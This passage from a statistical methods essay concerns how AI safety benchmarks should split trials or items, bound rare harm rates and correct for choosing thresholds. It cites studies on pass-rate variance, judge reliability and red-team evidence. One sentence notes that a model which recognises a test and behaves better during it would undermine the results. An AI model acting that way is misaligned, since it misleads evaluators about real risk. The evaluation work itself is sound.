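Averaging over many splits makes the result much less arbitrary. For the listed items, it would cut the standard error from about 5 points to about 3.4. More splits can't lower the error beyond that, because they all reuse the same ten trials per item. As with cross-validation, the average describes the rule for making lists. A developer who then reports only the items that made most of the lists will reintroduce the bias.

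One split with a fixed seed is the better choice for publishing a single list of items. Averaging over several splits wastes less of the data if the aim is to compare rules or judge how stable a finding is.

### Evidence from other fields

Neufeld and colleagues tested this way of choosing and reporting on simulated regression data. They generated 10,000 datasets, each with 100 observations and 20 possible predictors, five of which had a real effect. They used a standard procedure to choose predictors on one part of the data, then computed confidence intervals for those predictors on the other part. For one predictor with a real effect, they recorded how often the procedure chose it and how often its interval then excluded zero.

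This is the test mentioned earlier, in which thinning performed almost identically to splitting whole observations. With either method, using a larger share of the data for choosing made the procedure more likely to find the predictor but less likely to confirm it. A benchmark whose items are all about equally informative would probably give a similar result. The main reason to prefer trial splitting for such a benchmark is that it allows conclusions about particular items.

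These simulations used normally distributed measurements. The researchers did not compare thinning with splitting whole observations on pass counts, because whole observations could not be split for that task. Their simulation with pass counts compared thinning only with using the same data twice.

They also applied thinning to real gene counts from 2,700 cells to decide how many underlying patterns to keep. As in their simulation, fitting and checking on the same data favoured ever more patterns, but after they split the counts, the error was clearly lowest at seven patterns. Rules of thumb had suggested about seven to twelve.

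Chen and Lei (2025), in *Compound Estimation for Binomials*, used binomial thinning to compare methods of estimating many rates at once. For example, the pass rate of a school with few pupils is noisy, and moving it towards the average of all schools often gives a more accurate estimate. How far to move it is a tuning choice, and judging that choice on the same data used to make it would favour whichever method fitted the noise best.

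They had three datasets. One gave the share of students at 423 US colleges who became inventors, and another compared the test pass rates of advantaged and disadvantaged pupils at 6,398 schools. These two contained only totals, so the researchers used the hypergeometric draw to hold out about 20% of each group. The third came from an experiment with fictitious job applications, four from white and four from Black applicants for each of 9,821 jobs. It recorded every application separately, so they held out one application from each group directly.

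Chen and Lei proved that the held-out counts rank methods fairly on average. Their own method had the lowest held-out error on all three datasets, beating the closest competitor by 0.9% on the college data, 1.2% on the school data and 4.2% on the job applications. Their table gives no margins of error, and a different random split might change the order on the two thinned datasets, where the gaps are about 1%. The work shows that binomial thinning is practical on real totals of very different sizes, but it is weaker evidence about which method is best.

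### The closest practice in AI evaluation

No published work appears to use binomial thinning on an AI safety benchmark. The nearest practice is to run a few trials of each item, drop the uninformative items and run more trials of the rest. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, do this in Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, a method for finding items that a model passes about half the time. They use it to test whether models refuse harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, follow detailed instructions and resist pressure to agree with a user's mistakes.

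The researchers created 500 candidate items for each of these four categories and ran nine models on each item 14 times. They dropped an item if every model either passed all 14 trials or failed all 14. They then ran each model 26 more times on each remaining item, for a total of 40 trials. They kept an item if at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of its 40 trials, and estimated the item's difficulty from the kept counts.

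They chose 14 trials because that is the smallest number that keeps the risk of wrongly dropping an item below 5%. In the worst case, one model has a true pass rate of 20% and the other eight never pass. That model has a 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%, chance of failing all 14 trials. They estimate that screening saves 15% of the trials on average, ranging from 3.5% for resisting pressure to 33.5% for following instructions.

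Wang and colleagues use all 40 trials for both the final filter and the difficulty estimates, so the 14 trials and the other 26 do not serve as separate tuning and reporting parts. The trials that decide whether an item stays also help determine its estimated difficulty, which can reintroduce selection bias.

The first screen inflates pass rates only slightly. In the worst case above, the items that survive would show an average pass rate of 20.3% over 40 trials, against a true 20%. The final filter can inflate them more. Suppose one model has a true pass rate of 15% on an item and the other eight never pass. The item stays only if that model passes at least 8 of its 40 trials, which happens about a quarter of the time. When it does, the model's observed pass rate averages about 23%, so the item looks easier than it is. The effect is much weaker for an item on which several models have middling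 pass rates, because that item would have stayed anyway.

A new model tested later on the kept items does not benefit directly from this luck, because its own trials were not used to choose those items. Errors in the difficulty estimates can still affect its result.

To remove the bias, the researchers could use the first 14 trials for both filters and estimate difficulty from only the other 26. For a model with a 50% pass rate, this would raise the standard error on a single item from 7.9 to 9.8 percentage points. Randomly splitting all 40 trials after the screening would not make the two parts independent, because the researchers would already have dropped items based on their first 14 trials, and the remaining counts would no longer be binomial.

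## Do the two parts stay independent when some items are harder than others?

The two parts stay independent if the claim concerns only the items in the benchmark. Each item's tuning and reporting counts come from separate trials with the same pass probability, and they are independent whether that probability is 90% or 10%. For a claim about new items, the parts are not independent, because the selection of items also involves chance and both parts use the same items. If the benchmark has unusually easy items, both parts will have high pass rates.

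### The luck that both parts share

In the earlier example, the model passes half of all possible items 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If a draw of 100 items includes 55 easy ones, the tuning and reporting parts will both average 54% instead of the population's 50%.

Two variances determine how much this matters. Item variance is the variance of the true pass rates across items. Here every rate is 40 percentage points from the average, so the item variance is 0.4² = 0.16. Trial variance is the average of p(1 − p) over the items, which here is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

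Let A and B be the overall pass rates in the two parts, and N the number of items. Over repeated draws of N items, the covariance of A and B has two components. The first is their average covariance when the items are fixed, which is zero because the counts are then independent. The second is the covariance of their expected values, which change from one draw of items to the next. Both expected values equal the average true pass rate of the items drawn, so this component is simply the variance of that average:

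Cov(A, B) = item variance / N

Each part also has noise from its own r₁ trials per item, which makes its variance (item variance + trial variance/r₁)/N. Dividing the covariance by this variance gives the correlation between two equal parts:

correlation = item variance / (item variance + trial variance/r₁)

With five trials per part, the correlation in the example is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.018), or 0.90. The shared luck has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, while each part's own trials add only 1.3 points, so the two parts typically differ by about 2 points. A developer who sees them agree might think the result is precise, when both could easily be 4 points too high or too low for new items.

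The correlation between the two parts does not depend on the number of items. A larger benchmark makes both parts more accurate, but they still share the same proportion of their random error. Adding trials to each part raises the correlation because it reduces the error they do not share. The correlation is zero only if every item has the same true pass rate.

The same correlation appears if the developer plots each item's tuning count against its reporting count. The points slope upwards because easy items score well in both parts, so the slope is not a sign that the split has failed.

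### How much items differ in practice

The usual measure of how much items differ is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the item variance divided by the sum of the item and trial variances. It is 0.64 in the example. In terms of ρ, the correlation between the parts is r₁ρ/(1 + (r₁ − 1)ρ). *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, uses the same expression for the reliability of an average over several runs.

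Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured these variances for 16 models on recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They ran each model five times on every problem with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one, and submitted each program to LeetCode's automatic judge. They dropped one problem because of missing responses, which left 99 problems and 15,840 scored runs.

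With the detailed prompt, the models passed all five runs or failed all five on an average of 79.7% of problems. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. These figures exclude two models whose settings were inconsistent or outside the researchers' control. The minimal prompt gave a similar median of 0.774. With an intraclass correlation of 0.744, the pass counts from two parts of five trials each would have a correlation of about 0.94.

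Zhou and colleagues also show that pooling all the runs and treating them as one binomial count typically gives a 95% interval that is 2.05 times too narrow for a claim about new problems and 1.96 times too wide for a claim about the fixed set. For GPT-4.1, which passed 59.6% of its runs, the pooled interval was 8.6 points wide. The correct widths were about 18 points for new problems and 4 points for the fixed set.

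Both errors come from how the pooled calculation treats item variance. It adds the item variance to the trial variance and divides the sum by the total number of runs. For new items, it should divide the item variance by the number of items only, because repeated runs don't produce new items. For the fixed set, it should leave out the item variance. With R runs per item and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the pooled interval is therefore too narrow for new items by a factor of √(1 + (R − 1)ρ) and too wide for the fixed set by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.744, both factors are about 2 for five runs per item. For ten runs, the first rises to 2.8 and the second stays the same.

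In simulations based on three of the models, the pooled intervals contained the true rate for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time, instead of 95%. They contained the true rate for the fixed set more than 99% of the time.

A developer can avoid the confusion by reporting an interval for each claim. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks for AI agents, computes one interval by resampling both the tasks and the three runs of each task, and another by resampling only the runs. The second interval is 0.305 to 0.326 for one agent's overall score.

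The figure of 0.744 comes from one benchmark, with the models set to a temperature of 0.3. A higher temperature makes a model's word choices more random and would probably increase the trial variance. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports a wider range on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, mostly with 64 trials per question. The intraclass correlation was 0.304 for GPT-4o with web search on the hardest questions and 0.774 for GPT-5 with web search on easier ones. With five trials per part, these figures give correlations of 0.69 and 0.94 between the two parts.

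Safety prompts also differ in how consistently they produce the same result. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran four open-weight models on 876 harmful requests and had a judge model label each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At a temperature of 1, between 76% and 87% of requests received the same label on all five runs.

That alone doesn't prove that the requests differ much. If a model had a 4% chance of complying with each request, 82% would still show no compliance in five runs. Larsen's breakdown by category is better evidence. Copyright requests had a compliance rate of 45.9%, the highest of any category, and 89% of them had unstable labels, while none of the 15 self-harm requests had unstable labels. A benchmark that happened to include many copyright requests would make a model look more compliant in both parts of a split.

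### Why more trials help so little with new items

Suppose the intraclass correlation is 0.744 and the developer has ten trials per item. Reporting on five trials per item instead of ten widens the interval for new items by less than 2%, whereas reporting on half of the items widens it by 41%.

Trial splitting therefore loses little precision, but only because the trials it sets aside hold little information about new items. Zhou and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number of runs would make the interval only 14% narrower than with a single run for the typical model, and 23% narrower for the model that gained most.

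The best number of trials depends on what a new item costs. If a new item costs c_item and a trial costs c_trial, the number of trials per item that gives the most precise result for new items on a fixed budget is

R* = √(trial variance × c_item / (item variance × c_trial))

On their benchmark, five trials per problem would be best if a new problem cost as much as 73 to 88 runs, depending on how they averaged the models' variances. The same formula implies that ten trials would be best if a new problem cost as much as about 300 to 360 runs. Items that take expert labour to write could easily cost that much, so ten trials may be reasonable on a safety benchmark. Whatever an item costs, the developer needs at least two trials per item to estimate the trial variance.

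### Which claims need item splitting

Trial splitting supports claims about the items in the benchmark, such as the pass rate on a list of mastered items or whether the model's true rate on these 100 items exceeds a pass bar. Item splitting is necessary when the developer uses results to choose something, such as a prompt, a score cut-off or a way of training the grader, and then claims that it will work on new items.

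Suppose a developer tries ten prompts on the same 100 items, and each prompt makes a different random half of the items easy. With every prompt, the model passes easy items 90% of the time and the others 10%, so all ten are equally good on new items. The developer picks the prompt with the highest pass rate on the tuning part. On average, that prompt will score 56.5% on the tuning part and 55.8% on the reporting part, but only 50% on new items.

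The 55.8% is a correct estimate for these 100 items, because the chosen prompt suits them slightly better. But switching to the reporting part removed only 0.7 of the 6.5 points of apparent improvement. The share that remained, 90%, is the correlation between the parts. If the developer had chosen the prompt on 50 items and reported on the other 50, the reported rate would have averaged 50%, with a standard error of about 6 points, and would not have covered the items used for choosing.

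Splitting both the items and the trials allows both kinds of claim. For an item cut-off, the developer divides the items at random into groups A and B, then deals every item's trials into two parts:

| | Tuning trials | Reporting trials |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, 50 items | Choose the cut-off and list the items that meet it | Measure the listed items, for a claim about these items |
| Group B, 50 items | List the items that meet the same cut-off | Measure the listed items, for a claim about how the rule works on new items |

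Group B needs its own tuning trials because the cut-off must be applied to some of its results to produce the list of mastered items. Using separate trials for the report solves the earlier problem with item splitting, where the same results would have both selected the mastered items and measured them. If a choice produces no list, as with a prompt, all of group B's trials can go towards the report.

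A gap between the groups suggests that the choice suited group A's items in particular. In the ten-prompt example, the winner would average about 58% on group A's reporting trials and 50% on group B. With 50 items per group, though, a single gap of 8 points could easily be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues tested how well a few runs can estimate the intraclass correlation. They estimated it from two or three runs on about half of the problems, then compared the result with an estimate from unused runs on the other half. The two estimates typically differed by 0.11. They still differed by 0.08 when all five runs were used on both halves, so most of the disagreement came from the halves containing different problems.

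Item splitting also assumes that the items are a fair sample of the population the claim is about. The LeetCode problems were the newest available, and Zhou and colleagues say that treating them as a random sample is an idealisation. Results from two random halves of a narrow benchmark can agree perfectly even if neither half resembles the tasks the claim covers.

### Splitting rows instead of questions

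Item splitting fails if related data end up on both sides. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects an example of this from its earlier versions. The aim was to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states, to tell which of two replies a person had preferred.

Kirin made two rows of data from each pair of replies: the difference between the model's internal states for the two replies, and the same difference with its sign reversed. Splitting the rows at random put sign-reversed copies of many training rows in the test set. Any probe that got the original row right would automatically get its copy right. The reported accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 61.5% in the corrected version, which keeps both rows from each pair on the same side of the split.

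The same mistake made a second probe, which labelled single replies as preferred or rejected, look worse than chance. For 74% of its test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training data with the opposite label. The probe learned to recognise the pair and tended to give the other reply's label, so it was right only 21.75% of the time. Kirin first interpreted this as a finding about how the model represents preferences. When both replies in each pair were kept on the same side of the split, accuracy was 54.9%.

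In a companion paper, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), duplicate identification numbers caused a subtler version of the problem by putting 195 mathematics items on both sides of the split. A probe for picking the best answer scored 0.669 with those items and 0.627 without them, although a change in how Kirin counted ties may explain a small part of the difference.

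Trial splitting puts every item in both parts by design, as Kirin did by accident. This is correct only when the claim is about those items, not new ones.

Items written from a common template raise the same problem. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, trained a model to refuse to act on claims that the evidence did not support. Correct refusals rose from 25% to 100% of 40 rated outputs, and the 95% interval for the final rate started at 91.2%. Yin acknowledges that this interval treats the outputs as independent, but they came from only eight task templates. If all the outputs from a template succeeded or failed together, there would be eight independent results, and the same formula would give an interval starting at 68%.

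A developer with 100 items from 20 templates should therefore assign whole templates to group A or group B. For trial splitting on the fixed benchmark, shared templates are not a problem as long as each item's trials are independent.

### Splitting the total instead of each item's count

A developer who has only the benchmark's total, such as 500 passes in 1,000 trials, might split it with a single hypergeometric draw. This split is valid if every item has the same pass probability, but if the probabilities differ, the two parts are negatively correlated with the set of items held fixed.

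The single draw is equivalent to shuffling all 1,000 trials together and dealing them into two piles of 500. The trials of easy items may not divide evenly, and each extra one in the first pile leaves one fewer for the second. With an even split and a large number of trials, the correlation is approximately

−item variance / (item variance + 2 × trial variance)

where the item variance is now the variance among the items in the benchmark. If half of the items have a 90% pass rate and the rest 10%, the correlation is −0.16/0.34, or −0.47. When the tuning part comes out 2 points above the true rate, the reporting part will average about 1 point below it. On a test of harmful behaviour, a worrying tuning result would tend to be followed by a falsely reassuring report. Splitting each item's count separately and then adding up the parts avoids the problem.

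Biologists face a harder version of this problem in gene-expression analysis. They often sort cells into types by gene activity, then test which genes differ between the types. To avoid using the same data twice, they can thin the measurements into two parts, sort the cells using one and run the tests on the other. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (Hivert, Agniel and colleagues, 2024) examines this approach when the data contain hidden clusters, such as unidentified cell types.

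Splitting normally distributed measurements correctly requires the variance within each cluster. Analysts who don't know the clusters can estimate only the overall variance, which also includes the differences between clusters. If they split with the overall variance, the two parts have a covariance within each cluster equal to the within-cluster variance minus the overall variance, which is typically negative. This is like splitting a benchmark's total as if all the items were alike. With the correct variances, the parts are independent within each cluster and share only the differences between clusters, just as the parts of a benchmark share the differences between items.

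A benchmark developer has the advantage of knowing which item each trial belongs to, whereas biologists have to discover the clusters from the same data they want to split.

Hivert and colleagues found another problem that could also affect developers. They took 454 bone-marrow cells of one kind from a single donor, where they expected no clusters, and thinned the counts for 500 genes into two parts, one gene at a time. When they sorted the cells into two groups using one part and tested for differences on the other, the false-positive rate was 100% instead of the intended 5%. The activity of different genes was correlated, so one gene's first part still helped to predict another gene's second part. When they formed the groups separately for each gene, the false-positive rate was 5%.

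Trials of different items can be linked in a similar way. A server overloaded for an evening may cause failures on many items, and splitting those trials at random will put some of the failures in each part.

### When the trials of one item are linked

So far we have assumed that each item's trials are independent given its pass probability. If they are not, trial splitting can fail even for a claim about the fixed benchmark.

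Caching is an extreme case. Suppose the model's true pass rate is 50% on every item, but the testing system saves the first response to each prompt and returns it for the other nine trials. Every item will then have ten passes or none, so its two parts will have five passes each or none at all. About 50 items will meet a cut-off of 4 passes in 5 tuning trials, and they will pass all their reporting trials. The reported pass rate will be 50 points too high even though the developer split the trials correctly.

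Running a model at temperature zero can produce the same pattern for a different reason. The model always picks the most likely next word, so in principle it gives the same response every time. A 100% pass rate is then correct for those prompts at that setting, but ten trials provide no more information than one. They also don't show how often the model would pass at the temperature its users will have.

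In practice, responses at temperature zero vary slightly. Larsen found that between 5% and 12% of requests changed label across five runs, depending on the model. The likely causes were inconsistency in the judge and small differences in how graphics processors carry out the calculations. For one model, the judge alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 changes.

Weaker correlations between trials matter too. If any two trials of an item have a correlation of κ (from causes other than its true pass rate), the pass counts of two parts with r₁ trials each have a correlation of r₁κ/(1 + (r₁ − 1)κ). With five trials per part and κ = 0.1, this is 0.36. If every item also has a true pass rate of 50%, and the variation shared by its trials follows a beta distribution, items that pass at least 4 of 5 tuning trials will average about 63% on their reporting trials.

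### Ten ratings of one response are not ten trials

To save money, a developer might run the model once on each item and have a judge model rate the response ten times. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested how useful such repeated ratings are. They had seven judge models rate 250 answers to reasoning questions, ten times each under three prompts, and compared the ratings with human labels.

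On the main set of 150 answers, two ratings of the same answer had a correlation between 0.50 and 0.93, even among answers with the same human label. With correlation ρ, n ratings hold as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81. This number can never exceed 1/ρ, so adding more ratings hardly helps. For the judge with the lowest correlation under the standard prompt, going from 10 to 20 ratings would raise the equivalent number of independent ratings only from 1.81 to 1.89.

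Zhang and Martinez fitted a statistical model that ignored the correlation and treated ratings as independent. Its 95% intervals for how often a judge accepted wrong answers missed the human-based figure in all 42 settings they tried.

This can happen even if the ratings do not influence one another. A judge that misunderstands an answer will tend to misunderstand it every time. The researchers' preferred statistical model gives each answer its own chance of acceptance and treats the ratings as independent given that chance. Under that model, a developer could split ten ratings of an answer into two independent parts. But both parts would repeat the judge's mistake about that answer, and both would depend on how well the evaluated model happened to do on its only run.

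Perfect consistency can be equally misleading. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot with 20 responses in which a judge's scores did not change between runs, giving a reliability coefficient of 1.000. A bad judge whose scores never changed would have got the same coefficient. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on model ratings, explains that effects tied to a particular prompt and judge stay the same across runs, so more runs can't average them out. Using several wordings of the scoring instructions at least shows how much the wording matters.

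### Checks before relying on the split

Comparing the two parts after a random deal can't show whether an item's trials are linked, because the deal divides the item's passes with the same probabilities however those passes came about. Checking for links requires data on the order of the trials, when each one ran or which machine ran it.

The simplest check is to look for identical responses. Several word-for-word copies of a long response at a temperature well above zero suggest caching. An intraclass correlation close to 1 is another warning sign, although it can also mean that each item is either very easy or very hard.

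To estimate the intraclass correlation, the developer first calculates r/(r − 1) × (observed pass rate) × (1 − observed pass rate) for each item, where r is its number of trials. For an item with 7 passes in 10 trials, this gives 10/9 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 0.23. The average of these values over all items estimates the trial variance. To estimate the item variance, the developer divides the trial variance by r and subtracts the result from the variance of the observed pass rates.

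Zhou and colleagues also checked whether results depended on a run's number. The average pass rates for the five runs differed by at most 0.8 points with the detailed prompt and 1.4 with the minimal one, which is consistent with chance. On problems with mixed results, neighbouring runs agreed 49.7% of the time and other pairs 51.9%, with no clear sign of a link. But the researchers did not know the order in which the batch jobs processed the runs, so these checks could not detect gradual changes or a cache that affected all five runs equally. They recommend recording the time of each request or shuffling the order.

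A stronger check is to run the trials in separate batches, such as five per item on Monday and five on Thursday, with caching turned off. If the trials are independent and conditions are the same, two trials of an item should agree as often within a day as across days. In the all-50% example, both agreement rates should be about 50%. If trials on the same day have a correlation of 0.1, they will agree about 55% of the time. With 100 items, that 5-point gap is roughly three times its standard error.

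If the check finds that trials within a batch are linked, the developer should assign whole batches to the tuning part or the reporting part. Assigning individual trials at random is safer when trials are independent, but here it would spread each batch's shared effects over both parts. With only two batches, a change in conditions between them could make the parts' pass rates differ, so it is better to run several short batches and assign them at random.

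For item splitting, Kirin recommends counting the source units that appear on both sides, which should be zero. On a safety benchmark, the unit might be a question, a template or a document used to write several items. Kirin's duplicate numbers show that the count is only as accurate as the unit labels, so it also helps to search for near-identical text.

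## Is splitting better than using every trial and correcting for the choice?

Trial splitting removes the bias from choosing a threshold after seeing the results, but it leaves the tuning trials out of the reported figure. A developer can instead use all 1,000 trials both to choose and to report, and widen the margin of error to allow for the choice. The better method depends mainly on how many options the developer considered and how rare the outcome is.

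### What a split costs

At a pass rate near 50%, keeping only half of the trials for the report widens the 95% interval from ±3.1 to ±4.4 percentage points, a factor of √2. Rare outcomes cost more. Suppose the benchmark tests for harmful behaviour, so a pass is a harmful response (safety engineers would call it a failure), and the model gives none in n independent trials. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

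upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 1,000 trials the bound is 0.30%, and with 500 it is 0.60%. For large n the bound is close to 3/n, so halving the trials doubles it.

A handful of harmful responses makes the outcome of the split less predictable. Suppose the model gives three, each on a different item. Each is equally likely to land in either part, so there is a 25% chance that all three land in the same one. The whole pool would give an upper bound of 0.77%. The reporting part gives one of these:

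| Harmful responses in the reporting part | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 95% upper bound | 0.60% | 0.95% | 1.25% | 1.54% |

One time in eight, the developer would report no harmful responses in 500 trials while knowing of three in the tuning part. The bound of 0.60% comes from a valid procedure, but publishing it alone would mislead readers. The split determines which trials the developer uses to measure the rate, but it doesn't justify leaving out harmful responses found in the others.

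These bounds apply to the fixed benchmark. Differences between items widen every interval for new items, with or without a split.

### Which interval to use for small counts

The usual 95% interval relies on a normal approximation: the observed rate, plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/n). If there are no passes, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the developer knew the rate exactly. For three passes in 1,000 trials, it includes negative rates:

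| Method | 95% interval for 3 passes in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.04% to 0.64% |
| Wilson | 0.10% to 0.88% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.11% to 0.87% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.06% to 0.87% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every rate that an exact binomial test would not reject. It covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, usually more, so it tends to be wider than necessary. The Bayesian interval is based on a prior in which all rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely. After s passes in n trials, the rate has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Wilson's method uses a normal approximation but calculates the margin of error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one, so the interval does not shrink to zero width when every trial passes or every trial fails.

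Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true pass rates at random, generated 200 sets of results for each rate and benchmark size, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95%. A bootstrap can't help when there are no passes, because every resample will also have none.

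Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over Clopper–Pearson because they are narrower. But their main simulation drew true rates evenly between 0 and 100%, so few were near zero. For an upper bound on a rare harm, Clopper–Pearson's guaranteed coverage is probably worth a little extra width. The three better methods in the table above have almost the same upper limit anyway.

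### What a clean result can establish

Several papers from 2026 work out what a developer can claim after seeing no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many trials a developer must run for a model with a given harm rate to have less than a 5% chance of showing no failures. It takes 299 trials for a harm rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. The largest of the eight evaluation suites that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts.

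In the running example, a clean result on either the whole pool or a half-size reporting part rules out a 1% rate, so splitting does not affect that decision. Ruling out 0.5% takes 598 clean trials, which only the whole pool can supply. Neither the whole pool nor the half is large enough to rule out 0.1%.

Kaur also measures how far a clean result should shift belief between two possible harm rates. Starting from even odds between 1% and 0.5%, 1,000 clean trials give odds of 154 to 1 in favour of the lower rate, and 500 give 12 to 1. Between 0.1% and 0.05%, even 1,000 clean trials give only about 1.6 to 1. By Kaur's formula, a single harmful response is stronger evidence than a clean result when the harm rate is below about 0.07% with 1,000 trials, or about 0.13% with 520. This is another reason to disclose harmful responses in the tuning part.

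These sample sizes assume that the trials are independent and that the prompts resemble what the model will meet in use. Kaur points out that without a link between the test prompts and those met in use, a clean result on one set puts no limit on the harm rate for the other. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it would also break that link. Clustering weakens the evidence too. If trials of the same item have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 trials on 100 items give about as much information as 526 independent ones. Kaur warns against putting this smaller number into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which needs a real count of independent trials, and suggests modelling the clustering directly.

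Kaur's example of unclear reporting is the model card for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model. The card reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card does not give the number of such responses among the 1,640. A reader can calculate an interval for the share of prompts but not for the share of responses. Publishing each prompt's pass count would have allowed both.

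Testing alone is impractical for showing that failures are extremely rare. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that it takes about three billion runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a program fails at most once in a billion runs. If a mathematical proof rules out failures on all but a thousandth of the program's inputs (weighted by how often they occur), testing the remainder takes only about three million runs.

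Such proofs are infeasible for large AI models. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, note that exact verification becomes impractical beyond a few thousand artificial neurons, and propose statistical certificates instead. They use the same one-in-a-billion limit, borrowed from aviation, in a worked example about automatic braking. They suggest calculating the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average. At 99% confidence, that inequality would require about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples, while the exact binomial bound requires 4.6 billion samples with no failures. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bound is very conservative, and their example does not test a real braking system.

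Analysing a task with several steps requires a further assumption about what happens after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a published test of Gemini 1.0 on a task with four milestones. The testers started the model from a prepared state at each milestone ten times, and it failed every time. The paper calculates how many attempts, each a single try at one milestone, a deployed agent could make while keeping its chance of finishing the whole task below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it could make at least 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, it could make only 10.

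Splitting would greatly weaken the bound here. With five failed runs per milestone instead of ten, the formula for an agent that restarts after every failure gives 15 attempts instead of 169. The bound multiplies the upper limits on the success rates of four milestones, and halving the data nearly doubles each limit. The calculation also assumes that a deployed agent never has a better chance at a milestone than it had from the prepared state, which the test did not check.

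### Fixing the threshold in advance

The simplest way to keep every trial is to write down the threshold before anyone sees the results. The report can then use all 1,000 trials, with an ordinary interval and no correction.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gives an example in which none of 20 components triggered a false alarm, so the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate was 13.9%. This was below the 20% tolerance the researchers had set beforehand, so the evaluation passed. With a tolerance of 10%, it would have needed at least 29 components without a false alarm to pass. A team that set its tolerance after seeing the 13.9% limit could always choose one high enough to pass.

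Levy and Perl want a public authority to fix the acceptable failure rate. They compare this rate to a speed limit, which reflects how much risk a society will accept and which engineers cannot derive from test data. An outside authority would also make it harder for the developer to move the threshold later.

Fixing a pass bar or a score cut-off in advance solves the problem completely, provided the developer doesn't change anything else after seeing the results. Fixing an item cut-off in advance doesn't solve it, because which items make the list still depends on luck. In the all-50% example, a cut-off of 8 passes in 10 would still give 82% even if it were fixed beforehand.

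### Correcting for a list of candidates

If the developer wants to choose after seeing the results but can list the options beforehand, the simplest correction is Bonferroni's:

1. List the K candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
2. For each candidate, calculate an interval from all the trials, with an error rate of 5%/K instead of 5%.
3. Choose any candidate, for any reason, and report its interval.

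With five candidates, each interval has a 1% chance of missing its true value, so the chance that any of them misses is at most 5%. The interval for whichever candidate the developer picks is therefore correct at least 95% of the time. This holds even if the candidates' results are closely related, as they are for neighbouring score cut-offs, although the correction is then stricter than necessary.

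The list must include every candidate the developer might have chosen. Three definitions of a pass combined with five cut-offs make 15 candidates, even if the final report mentions only one definition.

We can compare this with splitting by expressing both margins of error in standard errors of the whole pool. A half-and-half split has a margin of 1.96 × √2, or 2.77. Under the normal approximation, Bonferroni's margin is 2.24 for two candidates, 2.58 for five, 2.73 for eight and 2.77 for nine. Bonferroni therefore gives the narrower interval for up to eight candidates, and the two methods are practically tied at nine. A judge model that scores from 1 to 10 has nine useful cut-offs, so interval width gives little reason to prefer either method.

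The same comparison applies to item splitting. In the earlier example with ten equally good prompts, using all 100 items with a Bonferroni correction gives a margin of 11.5 points for new items, and reporting on 50 items gives 11.4.

The break-even point of nine candidates applies only to two-sided 95% intervals and an even split. For a 95% upper bound, which most safety claims need, it is about five candidates at a pass rate of 50% and about seven at 2%. If there are no passes, it is exactly 20, because 0.05/20 is the square of 0.05. For two-sided 99% intervals, it is about 37. If the developer reserves 80% of the trials for reporting instead of half, splitting gives a narrower interval than Bonferroni even with only two candidates, but the choice is then based on only 200 trials.

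Bonferroni also leaves the reported pass rate too high. If eight independent candidates all have a true pass rate of 50%, the one that looks best will show about 52% on average. The interval is wide enough to allow for this, but a reader who remembers only the reported rate will be misled. Splitting avoids this problem because the rate from the reporting part is unbiased.

In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) use a Bonferroni correction to choose a prompt for a language model that blocks attacks on other AI systems. They generate a fixed pool of candidate prompts from training data, then test each one on separate labelled examples. For each prompt, they calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the share of attacks it misses, dividing the error rate by the number of prompts. Among the prompts whose bound is below the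 tolerance, they pick the one that lets through the most harmless requests. In held-out tests on four datasets, the chosen prompts' rates of missed attacks stayed within the tolerance.

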